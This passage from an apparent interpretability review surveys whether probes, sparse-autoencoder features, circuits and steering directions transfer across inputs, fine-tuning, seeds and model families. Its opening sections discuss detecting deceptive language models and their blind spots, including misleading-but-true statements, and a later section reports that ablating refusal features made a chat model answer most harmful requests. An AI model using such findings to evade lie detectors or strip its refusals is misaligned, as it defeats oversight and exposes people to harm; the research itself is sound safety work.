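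Several results suggest that more varied training data helps. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) reports scores of about 0.98 on unseen writing styles for probes trained on a range of styles. But in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved the AUROC by 0.032 with a single general-purpose probe, compared with 0.108 when they matched a probe to each type of deception. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because they chose the probes with hindsight, though simulations suggested that it is achievable if the type of deception is known in advance.

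Detectors that work on lies researchers prompt a model to tell may not work on models trained to lie. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) included tests on 13 models whose hidden beliefs researchers had confirmed from the models' written reasoning. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on prompted lies. A language model that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had used that reasoning to confirm the beliefs. Even a perfect lie detector would miss some deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false.

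### Lies and honest answers in the same words

The hardest test of a feature keeps the wording fixed. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that four models produced, includes cases in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.12 on these cases. A rule that checks only whether the reply denies knowledge scores 0.916 without using any activations. A probe therefore has to beat 0.916 before its score is evidence that it detects more than a denial.

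Al Zami and colleagues selected the replies that consisted of exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. They then tested directions built by comparing the model's activations when it played deceptive and honest characters. On these replies, every such direction in Llama's middle layer scored within the range that covered 95% of 1,000 random directions.

Another direction was built from 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identically worded honest denials in two models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. But it may partly reflect the topics of the questions, because a text classifier could tell the two sets apart 95% of the time.

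A practical detector needs both a good ranking and a threshold that still works on new data. In the middle layer, a probe trained in the standard way ranked the false denials well but caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold, which flags 1% of ordinary answers.

### SAE features as classifiers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without using labels, which might make those directions less likely to pick up accidents of a labelled dataset. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs make better classifiers on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a tweet is happy. They trained one logistic regression on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and another on an SAE's version of them. According to *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025), the SAE added no predictive power,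 even when labelled examples were scarce, unbalanced or partly wrong. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B, where four simpler methods beat the SAE, including asking a language model directly. After these studies, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activations, so using it can't improve a classifier that has enough data. The results therefore show that SAEs are not especially useful for detection, but they don't show that SAE features aren't units, because a feature could follow a distinction that the network uses and still match a human label poorly.

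They argue that these studies specified the concept in advance, whereas SAEs are good at suggesting concepts nobody had thought of. For example, Movva and colleagues trained SAEs on representations of news headlines, looked for features that predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and turned these into plain-English hypotheses. This is a reasonable defence of SAEs as a tool, but a hypothesis about headlines can hold for new headlines because of what readers like, even if the feature isn't a real unit of any network. Researchers still have to test hypotheses about a network on new data, and a supervised probe may be better for that.

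Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) offer one reason why a single SAE feature makes a poor classifier in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features responded to only one of these concepts, but each concept was spread over many features, and predictions kept improving until they used at least ten features. They also correlated pairs of concepts in the training data, for instance by making most science sentences positive. Above a correlation of 0.5, most methods, including supervised probes, became worse at isolating the concepts.

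### Steering

A probe can read a concept from a direction with high accuracy even when steering along that direction doesn't reliably change the model's behaviour. Joshi and colleagues cite work by Daniel Tan and colleagues (2024) as an example. Researchers should report how often steering has the opposite of its intended effect, since an average can hide those cases, and repeat the test with reworded prompts.

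Steering can also change things that nobody intended to change. Mueller and colleagues steered the SAE feature with the most influence on each concept and measured

selectivity = |change in the target concept| / Σ |change in each unrelated concept|

Average selectivity was between 0.25 and 0.33 in eleven of the twelve comparisons, and 0.62 in the other. These figures are low partly because the side effects are summed over about eight unrelated values, such as past tense or the news category. A selectivity of 0.3 means that the typical side effect was roughly 40% as large as the intended effect, which is still substantial for features that had each seemed to represent one concept. The researchers set each feature to five times its highest value in the training data, so some of the side effects may come from these unnaturally high activations.

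The side effects were predictable, however. When Mueller and colleagues steered two features together, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with R² between 0.93 and 1.00. A claim that lists all of a feature's effects therefore did project to new combinations, even though "this feature controls sentiment" fails as an interventional claim.

### A direction that reads well and steers badly

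Ying and colleagues tested reading and steering with the same kinds of truth direction. Their most general direction classified statements with an accuracy of between 85% and 100%, depending on the type, so the reading claim held across a wide range of material. To test the interventional claim, they added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B while it considered 1,024 factual questions. For each question, they measured

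log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

where the wrong answer was of the same type, such as another person's name. Steering with directions specific to one type of truth raised this difference by 0.05 on average, but steering with the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In terms of odds, the specific directions made the right answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and the general direction made it about 7% less likely.

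These effects are small, and all the questions were factual. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction did badly because it also contains variation related to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even worse. It might do better on other kinds of question.

A direction can be informative without being something the network uses. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle, but he doesn't believe them or act on them. Similarly, a probe can combine several signals into an accurate judgment of whether a statement is true, even though no later layer computes that judgment.

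A direction can also work for steering but fail at detection. In a small test by Al Zami and colleagues, steering with the directions based on deceptive and honest characters made a model less likely to reveal a hidden fact. In Llama, however, those directions did not distinguish a false "I do not know the answer" from an honest one.

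## Testing a unit after fine-tuning

Most of the tests so far kept the network fixed and changed its inputs. Fine-tuning makes it possible to change the network and keep the inputs fixed. It trains a finished network further on a narrower set of data, such as conversations or arithmetic problems. Developers use it to turn a *base model*, which only continues text, into a chatbot. The fine-tuned variant starts from the original's weights, so every head in the original has an obvious counterpart in the variant. If a unit worked in the original but fails in the variant on the same prompts, something the extra training changed must have caused the failure.

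A success is less informative if training changed the model very little. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that the activations of some variants made by reinforcement learning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's. Almost any probe that worked on the base model would also have worked on these variants, so Tsatsos excluded them from the study.

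The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning has changed a network. A common method called *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation) leaves each weight matrix W unchanged and adds a correction BA to it, where B and A are two narrow trainable matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the correction has rank 8, B and A together contain only 0.4% as many numbers as W. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used LoRA to train parameters amounting to 1.7% of a network, and its accuracy at addition and subtraction rose from 18% to 80%.

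### The old unit first, a new search last

The test has three steps:

1. Run the old unit on the new model without adjusting it. A circuit keeps its components and method of ablation, a probe keeps its weighting and threshold, and an SAE keeps its dictionary.
2. Give both models the same prompt and copy activations from one to the other. If the copied activations work in their new setting, the two models still use compatible formats at that point.
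3. Search for a new unit in the fine-tuned model and compare it with the old one. Repeat the search on the original model with fresh prompts, to see how much the result varies when the network hasn't changed.

Repeated searches of a single network often find different connections, so starting with a new search could make an unchanged mechanism look new. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) keeps an SAE fixed for a similar reason, since any change in the features' activity must then come from the network. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies one SAE to every saved stage of training and measures each feature's drift as its average strength at the end minus its average strength at the start. With a similar comparison, *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) found that fine-tuning a Qwen model on mathematics problems mainly affected a small subset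 of features. However, if training creates a direction that the SAE's fixed dictionary lacks, the change will appear only as a larger reconstruction error.

### Entity tracking in four models

In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) carried out all three steps on *entity tracking*, the same box-recall task as entity binding, with seven boxes. They compared LLaMA-7B with three fine-tuned versions: Vicuna, trained on conversations; Goat, trained on arithmetic with LoRA; and FLoat, which they made themselves by training all the weights on Goat's data.

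In LLaMA-7B they found a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. *Structure readers* collect information about each statement, *position detectors* work out where the right object appeared, *position transmitters* pass that position on to the end of the prompt, and *value fetchers* attend to that position and copy the object. They then ran the same 72 heads in the other models, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average. Faithfulness here is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's.

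| Model | Full model's accuracy | Old circuit's accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Vicuna | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Goat | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| FLoat | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 0.01 or less, so the structural claim that these heads perform the task projected almost completely to Vicuna and largely to the other two models. In Goat, the old heads score 0.73, up from 0.66 in the original model, which accounts for 7 of the 16 percentage points of improvement.

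The functional claim also carried over. To test whether a group of heads transmits a position, Prakash and colleagues copied the group's activations from a prompt asking about the third box into one asking about the first. If it does, the model should name the third object in the second prompt, which is not the answer to either prompt. The heads responded the same way to such tests in all four models.

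Prakash and colleagues then copied activations from Goat and FLoat into LLaMA-7B on the same prompts. Copying the value fetchers' outputs raised LLaMA-7B to the fine-tuned models' accuracy, and copying the position transmitters' outputs also produced a substantial gain. The position transmitters' result is better evidence that fine-tuning improved a step the original model already had, because these heads act before the model has retrieved the object. The value fetchers copy the answer itself, so a more accurate model would be expected to supply better answers.

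A new search in Goat found 175 heads, including 54 of the original 72 in the same groups. Prakash and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had added components to the circuit. But their method ranks heads without setting a cutoff, and they started with 200 heads for Goat and only 90 for LLaMA-7B before removing redundant ones. Goat's circuit also scored 0.77 when they ran it in LLaMA-7B, where the 72-head circuit scored 0.66, so at least some of the extra heads could already help before fine-tuning. This supports their broader conclusion that fine-tuning strengthened an existing mechanism, but weakens the claim that it added a hundred new heads.

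### Connections that change more than components

Wang and colleagues questioned whether this conclusion applies to tasks that the original model does badly. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of mathematics problem, including sums, number sequences and least common multiples. At the start and at ten later points in training, they searched for a circuit made up of the most important 5% of connections. They measured change as

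rate = average number of items that entered or left the circuit between checkpoints / number in the first circuit

and calculated it separately for components and connections. Connections changed two to three times as much as components. Both changed less as training went on, and the early layers changed least. The pattern also held when Wang and colleagues trained all the weights and when they used larger models from two other families.

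Part of the difference comes from how circuits are defined, because a head stays in a circuit as long as one of its connections does. If training replaces nine of a head's ten connections, nine connections have left the circuit and nine have entered, but no component has changed. The change rate also does not account for variation between searches, which was large for Makou and colleagues' copying circuits. Wang and colleagues measured how much the circuits changed when they altered some of the prompts, but they did not subtract this from the changes they attributed to training.

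Another of their experiments suggests that the changes do matter. They gave extra trainable parameters to the five layers whose connections had changed most, then repeated the fine-tuning. Accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300 reached 82.7%, compared with 77.5% for five layers chosen at random. So the changes help show where training has the most effect, although they don't show that the network computes its answers in a new way.

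The two studies are compatible. Prakash and colleagues kept or removed whole heads, so they could not have seen rewiring among the heads they kept. Wang and colleagues didn't run the old circuits on the new models, so their evidence is about structure and leaves the functional and interventional claims untested. The training also differed, since LLaMA-7B could already track entities and its variants were trained on other things, whereas Pythia often failed at the sums it was then trained to do. There is no particular reason to expect a circuit that explains a model's wrong answers to explain the correct answers it gives after training.

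### Old dictionaries on chat models

SAEs trained on a base model usually reconstruct the chat version's activations well. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, inserted an SAE's reconstructions into the chat version of Mistral-7B and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The normal loss was 1.70, and setting the activations to zero raised it to 10.37. Tsatsos reports that the base SAE recovered 98.85% of this difference and an SAE trained on the chat model 99.01%, giving losses of about 1.80 and 1.79.

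The base SAE failed on a few activations of unusual size, mostly at the start-of-text marker. Kissane and colleagues excluded these from most of the tests, but also found that training the SAE a little further fixed the problem. Transfer failed more seriously in the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much in fine-tuning. Transfer worked in its successor, Gemma 2. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that base SAEs did almost as well on the tuned 9B model as SAEs trained on that model.

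An SAE can score about equally well on a base model and its fine-tuned version and still be poor on both. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), SAEs trained on the 2B base model added 0.863 to its loss and 0.886 to that of its chat version. Moving the SAEs to the chat model therefore added little further loss, but an increase of 0.86 divides the typical probability of the right token by about 2.4, so the SAEs left out a lot in both models.

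In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of new text from the effect of a new model. They trained SAEs on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2–3%. Changing both at once would have made fine-tuning look responsible for a loss that came mostly from the text.

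The dictionary carried over to the fine-tuned model better than claims about when its features are active. On tokens where the two models' activations had clearly diverged, only 10% to 50% of the active features were active in both models, though the share is presumably higher on other tokens. Galichin and colleagues call this *feature drift* and argue that fine-tuning mostly reuses old directions in new circumstances.

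Their main example is refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They picked the 64 base-SAE features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the chat model, and did the same in the base model. Only five features were on both lists. They combined each set to approximate a known refusal direction, then removed the result from the chat model's activations. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10% with the features chosen in the chat model, but only to about 70% with those chosen in the base model. So the base model's dictionary contained directions that control refusal in the chat model, but researchers who looked only at the base model's behaviour would have picked the wrong ones.

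### Dictionaries for two models at once

To look for features that fine-tuning created, researchers can train one dictionary on both models together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced this tool, the *crosscoder*. It gives each feature a single strength f on each input but a separate direction in each model:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

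h_chat ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

A feature whose base direction has shrunk to zero length appears to exist only in the chat model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many such features in Gemma 2 2B were really present in both models. They traced this to the original training penalty, which for each feature is

f × (‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖)

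The penalty can shrink a base direction to zero when the feature is present but weaker in the base model (*complete shrinkage*). It can also split one shared feature into a base-only copy and a chat-only copy (*latent decoupling*). Suppose a shared feature has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model, so its penalty is 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. The two separate copies would each have a penalty of 1, for the same total of 2, so the penalty does not favor the single feature.

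A different rule, *BatchTopK*, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text, so splitting a feature uses two places instead of one. Minder and colleagues measured how much of each supposedly new feature they could find in the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 chat-only features from the original method failed this check, while most of those from BatchTopK passed. The features that passed included ones for false statements by the user and for several kinds of refusal. Later studies such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) and *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) use BatchTopK for this reason.

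Minder and colleagues also tested the features by intervention. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. They ranked the BatchTopK features by how specific to the chat model they seemed. Adding the more specific half of the top 3,176 reduced the divergence near the start of a reply by 50%, while adding the other half reduced it by 6%. Over whole replies, however, the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct mattered at least as much as the part it captured.

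Crosscoders can also make features look shared when they are not. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared two models with different architectures and found many "shared" features whose directions in the two models were nearly at right angles, and some whose directions were opposite. Researchers should therefore compare the directions as well as their lengths.

A harder problem is that crosscoders can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that activates in new circumstances, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Because f is the same for both models, a direction that the base model uses only for, say, legal warnings could look new when the chat model starts using it for refusals. Looking for the direction in the base model on a much wider range of text would help separate the two cases.

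### Probes that survive a rotation

Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then ran the probes unchanged on two fine-tuned versions of each model. One was the developer's chat version, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by *distillation*, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model. The probes' training prompts included alarming words in both harmful and harmless requests, such as "How can I kill a person?" and "How can I kill a Python process?"

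After fine-tuning, the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the probes' AUROC, which was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models, changed by −0.011 to +0.027 and was never more than 0.033 below that of a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model. On prompts from another source, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

If rotation by an angle θ were the only cause of loss, and the two classes formed equal round clouds, an old probe would keep cos θ of the separation between them. This predicts 82–86% for the distilled models, but the old probes kept 88–98%. They probably kept more because a probe's output changes only with movement along its weight vector, so any part of the rotation at right angles to that vector has no effect. Directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The angle alone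 is therefore poor evidence that a probe has stopped working.

The functional claim that survived is about how the probes rank requests. At their original threshold, the probes flagged 29–42% of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests on the base models and 38–68% on the distilled ones, so anyone who reuses a probe as an alarm needs to reset its threshold. These false alarms also suggest that the probes partly track how alarming a request sounds. Tsatsos ran no interventions to test whether the models use the direction.

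Other evidence on probes supports the same conclusion. Tsatsos cites Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), who found that probes trained on base models often transfer to chat versions. Tsatsos also describes a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in which directions that detected deliberately planted bad behaviour worked across models with different hidden goals if those models came from the same base model.

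There is less evidence that steering directions keep their effects, and whether they do may depend on the kind of fine-tuning. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compared three training methods on closely matched data: imitating example answers, imitating answers that include reasoning, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. In Tsatsos's summary, the method affects how a model computes refusal, and some methods produce a distinct mechanism. A refusal direction that works after one kind of safety training may therefore fail after another, even if both models started from the same weights and refuse the same requests.

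## Testing a unit on other training runs, model sizes and model families

Unlike a fine-tuned variant, a network trained separately from random weights has no obvious counterpart for each of the original's heads, because the numbering of heads is arbitrary. Before researchers can test whether a claim about a head projects to the new network, they have to find that head's counterpart, if it has one.

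### Finding a counterpart

The simplest way to match units across networks is by function. Researchers choose a behavioural test, such as attending to the previous token, and look for heads that pass it in each network. This is easy with attention heads because a head's attention weights form a table whose rows and columns are the tokens of the text. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) uses these tables to compare heads across seeds. But heads selected with a test are bound to pass it, so the match is informative only if researchers also check something the test didn't require, such as when the heads formed, where they are in the network, or what ablating them does.

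Researchers can match units by activation correlation without having a description of them. They run both networks on the same text and pair the units that are active on the same tokens. This suits neurons and SAE features because the dictionaries of two models have no built-in correspondence, as *What, Where, and How* (2026) points out. A high correlation shows that two units respond to the same inputs, but not that they have the same effect on the output.

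Researchers can also train a mapping that converts facts about one network's components into predictions about another's. A flexible enough mapping could fit two networks that have little in common, so researchers need to test the mapping on tasks they didn't use to train it.

### Other random seeds

The nearest target is a network with the same architecture and training data but a different seed. Trott studied previous-token heads in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each of these 36 networks read ten English stories at 16 stages of training. For each head h and each sentence of n tokens, Trott calculated

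R(h) = (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ A(i, i − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the attention that token i gives to the token before it, and the sum runs from the second token to the last. A head with an R of 0.9 gives 90% of its attention to the preceding token on average.

In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged at around 1,000 training steps, or about two billion tokens. A single curve based only on the training step explained 95% of the variation in the highest R across all the networks. In the larger models, this attention started to develop slightly earlier and reached higher peaks.

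The position of these heads was much less consistent. In the 14M model, they tended to form in either layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their positions showed only limited agreement between model sizes. The timing results also held when Trott used other measures, such as a head's attention to the previous token divided by its attention to the current one, but the positional results did not.

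All 36 networks had the same training data and a similar training recipe, which might explain why the timing was so regular. The result is good evidence that these heads will appear at 1,000 steps in another Pythia run, but weaker evidence that they will do so in another model family. Trott measured only attention, so the heads might use the information they attend to in different ways.

Other small studies have had mixed results. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found that heads that may help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words appeared at similar times in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M. But in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), one seed of a small network was about as accurate as the others but used a different circuit, with the specialised attention in layer 0 instead of layer 1.

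Neurons recur much less often than previous-token heads. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five seeds of each network by running them on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one network, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. Picking the best of many thousands of candidates would give a fairly high correlation even by luck, so they repeated the search after replacing the candidates with random mixtures of neurons from the same layer. A neuron's *excess correlation* is

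excess = average over the other networks of (best match among neurons − best match among mixtures)

If the best matches averaged 0.80 among neurons and 0.25 among mixtures, the excess would be 0.55. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was also about 1.3% in Pythia-160M, but it was 4.2% in GPT2-small.

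The universal neurons tended to have clear interpretations. Some responded to a particular letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text. They were also active less often than other neurons and had larger weights, which suggests that they matter to the network. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) supports this, finding that ablating universal neurons significantly worsened predictions. It also found that more than 80% of universal neurons remained universal at later stages of training.

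Because so few neurons are universal, a claim about an individual neuron will rarely project even to a retrained copy of the same model. The networks could still have the same features but mix them differently in their neurons.

### Other sizes in the same family

Larger models have more layers and more heads, so matching units by position makes even less sense. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed the circuits for four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*).

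Attention heads changed function within a single training run. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. When heads like this lost their functions, other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady.

To check whether the algorithm had changed as well, Tigges and colleagues worked out the circuit for indirect objects at the end of training, then measured how much the model depended on each of its steps at earlier stages and in larger models. For each step, they calculated

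share = effect of ablating the heads assigned to the step / effect of ablating every component that could contribute to it

with both effects measured on the logit difference between the two names. Suppose that ablating everything that feeds the name-movers lowers the difference by 2.0, and ablating only the S-inhibition heads' contribution lowers it by 1.4. The share for that step is then 70%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the shares were generally above 50%, and they were above 70% for the heads that directly affect the answer. They didn't shift dramatically when heads changed jobs.

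So the functional claim projected across a seventeenfold range of model sizes, while claims about particular heads failed even within one training run. However, Pythia-160M lacked the duplicate-token heads found in the larger models. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the scores of words that have already appeared, helped with the task in Pythia but hurt performance in GPT-2 small. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits.

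A share of 50% is low enough that other mechanisms could also contribute substantially. Tigges and colleagues took these measurements only after every type of head had appeared in the circuit, so the measurements show that the known steps stayed important but don't rule out other steps. All the models came from one family, and the tasks were easy enough for small models. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, would give different results.

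### A circuit in a 70-billion-parameter model

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions. They couldn't start from a circuit in a smaller model, because the smaller Chinchilla models cannot do the task. When asked for the letter of the right answer, the 7B model scored 26%, about the same as guessing, and the 70B scored 68%.

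The tools researchers developed on small models also worked on the large one. Lieberum and colleagues found 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect on the right letter's logit. Copying these components' activations from one question into another recovered most of the model's performance. Some of the attention heads were *correct-letter heads*, which attend to the label of the right answer and copy it to the output.

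Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions of such a head's inputs were enough to reproduce which label it attended to when the labels were A, B, C and D. They guessed that these dimensions represent an item's place in a list, such as "second item". If so, the same three dimensions should work with any labels.

The guess was only partly right. Changing the punctuation between the answers, or removing the introductory sentence, made no significant difference. But when the labels were random capitals such as O, E, B and P, attention based on the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the loss. When the labels were numbers, the correct-letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The model also did badly on the numbered version, so this result is weaker evidence about how the heads work when the model succeeds. The description "finds the nth item in a list" therefore projected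 only partly to new labels, although "copies the letter of the right answer" did project to new questions and formats.

### Predicting a larger model's circuit

A stricter test is to predict which components will matter in a larger model before searching it for a circuit. Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, start with a list s, which scores the importance of every head and MLP in the smaller model for a given task. A table of learned numbers W converts these into predicted scores for the larger model:

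ŝ = sW

For Llama-3 1B and 3B, s has 528 entries and ŝ has 700, so W contains 369,600 numbers. Each predicted score becomes a value m between 0 and 1, which determines how much of that component's normal activation to keep:

new activation = m × normal activation + (1 − m) × activation on a corrupted prompt

Training adjusts W to keep the larger model's output close to normal while keeping the average m low. In the hardest version of the test, Shao and colleagues trained W on all the tasks except one and predicted the circuit for the omitted task. They scored each prediction by its average faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes.

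The table gives averages over six tasks for Llama-3 and five for Qwen-2.5. "Direct search" means finding the circuit in the larger model itself. The last column shows what share of the direct search's advantage over a random mapping the prediction kept. Shao and colleagues instead divide the predicted score by the direct one. This makes poor predictions look better, because even a random mapping scores about 0.25.

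| Models | Random mapping | Direct search | Prediction | Advantage kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 1B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 146% |
| Llama-3, 1B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 44% |
| Llama-3, 3B to 8B | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 27% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.29 | 6% |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.31 | 8% |

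Predicting the 3B model's circuits from the 1B model worked better overall than searching for them directly, partly because the direct search scored only 0.25 to 0.28 on three of the six tasks, which is hardly better than random. On the other three, the direct search averaged 0.49 and the predictions averaged 0.44, so the predictions kept about 80% of the direct search's advantage over random.

Controls suggest that the mapping captured a real correspondence between the two models. When Shao and colleagues shuffled the smaller model's scores, the average prediction fell from 0.44 to 0.30. Shuffling the columns of W lowered it to 0.27, and matching components by relative depth alone gave 0.25. However, for four of the six tasks, the training tasks included a closely related one, such as addition when subtraction was left out, so the left-out task was often not very new.

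The scores only partly support Shao and colleagues' conclusion that transfer gets harder as the gap between models grows. The predictions from Llama-3 1B were about as good for the 8B model as for the 3B one. They kept a smaller share of the direct search's score on the 8B model mainly because the direct search worked much better there. For Qwen, the predictions barely beat a random mapping, even between the 0.5B and 1.5B models, which have nearly the same number of components (360 and 364). Something other than size must be responsible, but the experiments don't show what.

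### Other families and architectures

Models from different families can differ in their training data, tokens and architectural details. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which contains many parallel MLPs and uses only a few of them for each token.

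Xu chose heads whose attention patterns matched the head types known from GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, then replaced each group's output with its average. The table shows how much this changed the percentage of prompts for which the model's top answer was the right name.

| Heads ablated | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
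| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The most important type of head differed between models. Ablating previous-token heads ruined performance in Pythia but improved accuracy by 26 percentage points in OLMoE, so a prediction based only on Pythia would have been wrong. Xu found similar differences between models on three other tasks and concluded that the procedure for finding circuits carries over to new models but the circuits themselves do not.

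The results agreed more than this summary suggests. On a task that required recalling which city a person lives in, ablating previous-token heads lowered accuracy the most in both OLMo (by 32 points) and OLMoE (by 38 points). The results also depend on the measure. Ablating S-inhibition heads in OLMoE left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95, so those heads did contribute.

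The Pythia result seems to conflict with the finding by Tigges and colleagues that name-movers were central to the same task in that family. This may be partly because Tigges and colleagues selected only heads that copied names and whose ablation hurt performance, while Xu selected heads by attention alone. Ablating the name-movers and S-inhibition heads together made Pythia 1B prefer the wrong name, which suggests that other heads compensate when only the name-movers are ablated. Xu's prompts may also have been unusual, since GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of them, although earlier researchers had found a strong preference for it. Xu also tested only one training run per model, so what looks like a difference between families could be a difference between seeds.

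Some broader claims carry over between families. *Beyond Patching* (2026) grouped tasks by the components they share. The groups from GPT-2 small reappeared in Pythia-160M, except that a task about people's professions separated from the tasks about gender. A claim about which tasks share a mechanism can therefore project even when nobody can match heads between the two models.

Evidence also comes from Mamba models, which are not transformers. They have no attention heads and instead carry information forward in a running summary of fixed size. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, found that most SAE features in a transformer and a Mamba model were similar, and that Mamba's induction circuits had a similar structure to the transformer's. One difference was that Mamba writes information about a token into its summary one position late. The functional claim about induction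 therefore applies to more architectures than the structural claim that a pair of attention heads performs it.

### The universality hypothesis

In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues proposed the *universality hypothesis*, which holds that similar features and circuits form in many different networks. In a passage Trott quotes, they explain that if the strongest form of the hypothesis is true, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it to look up the parts of each new model. If the hypothesis is mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

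Much of the disagreement about universality comes from treating it as a single question. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish between networks that produce the same outputs, follow the same steps, represent the same information, or have individual components that specialise in the same way. The evidence from Pythia supports the claim that networks follow the same steps on one simple task, but neurons provide evidence against a strong claim that individual components specialise in the same way. *What, Where, and How*, which compares models of computer code, also divides universality into several questions and reports different answers to them.

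The *Platonic representation hypothesis* is a related idea about whole sets of activations. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if one model learns from text and another from images. Their main evidence was that more capable models had more similar representations.

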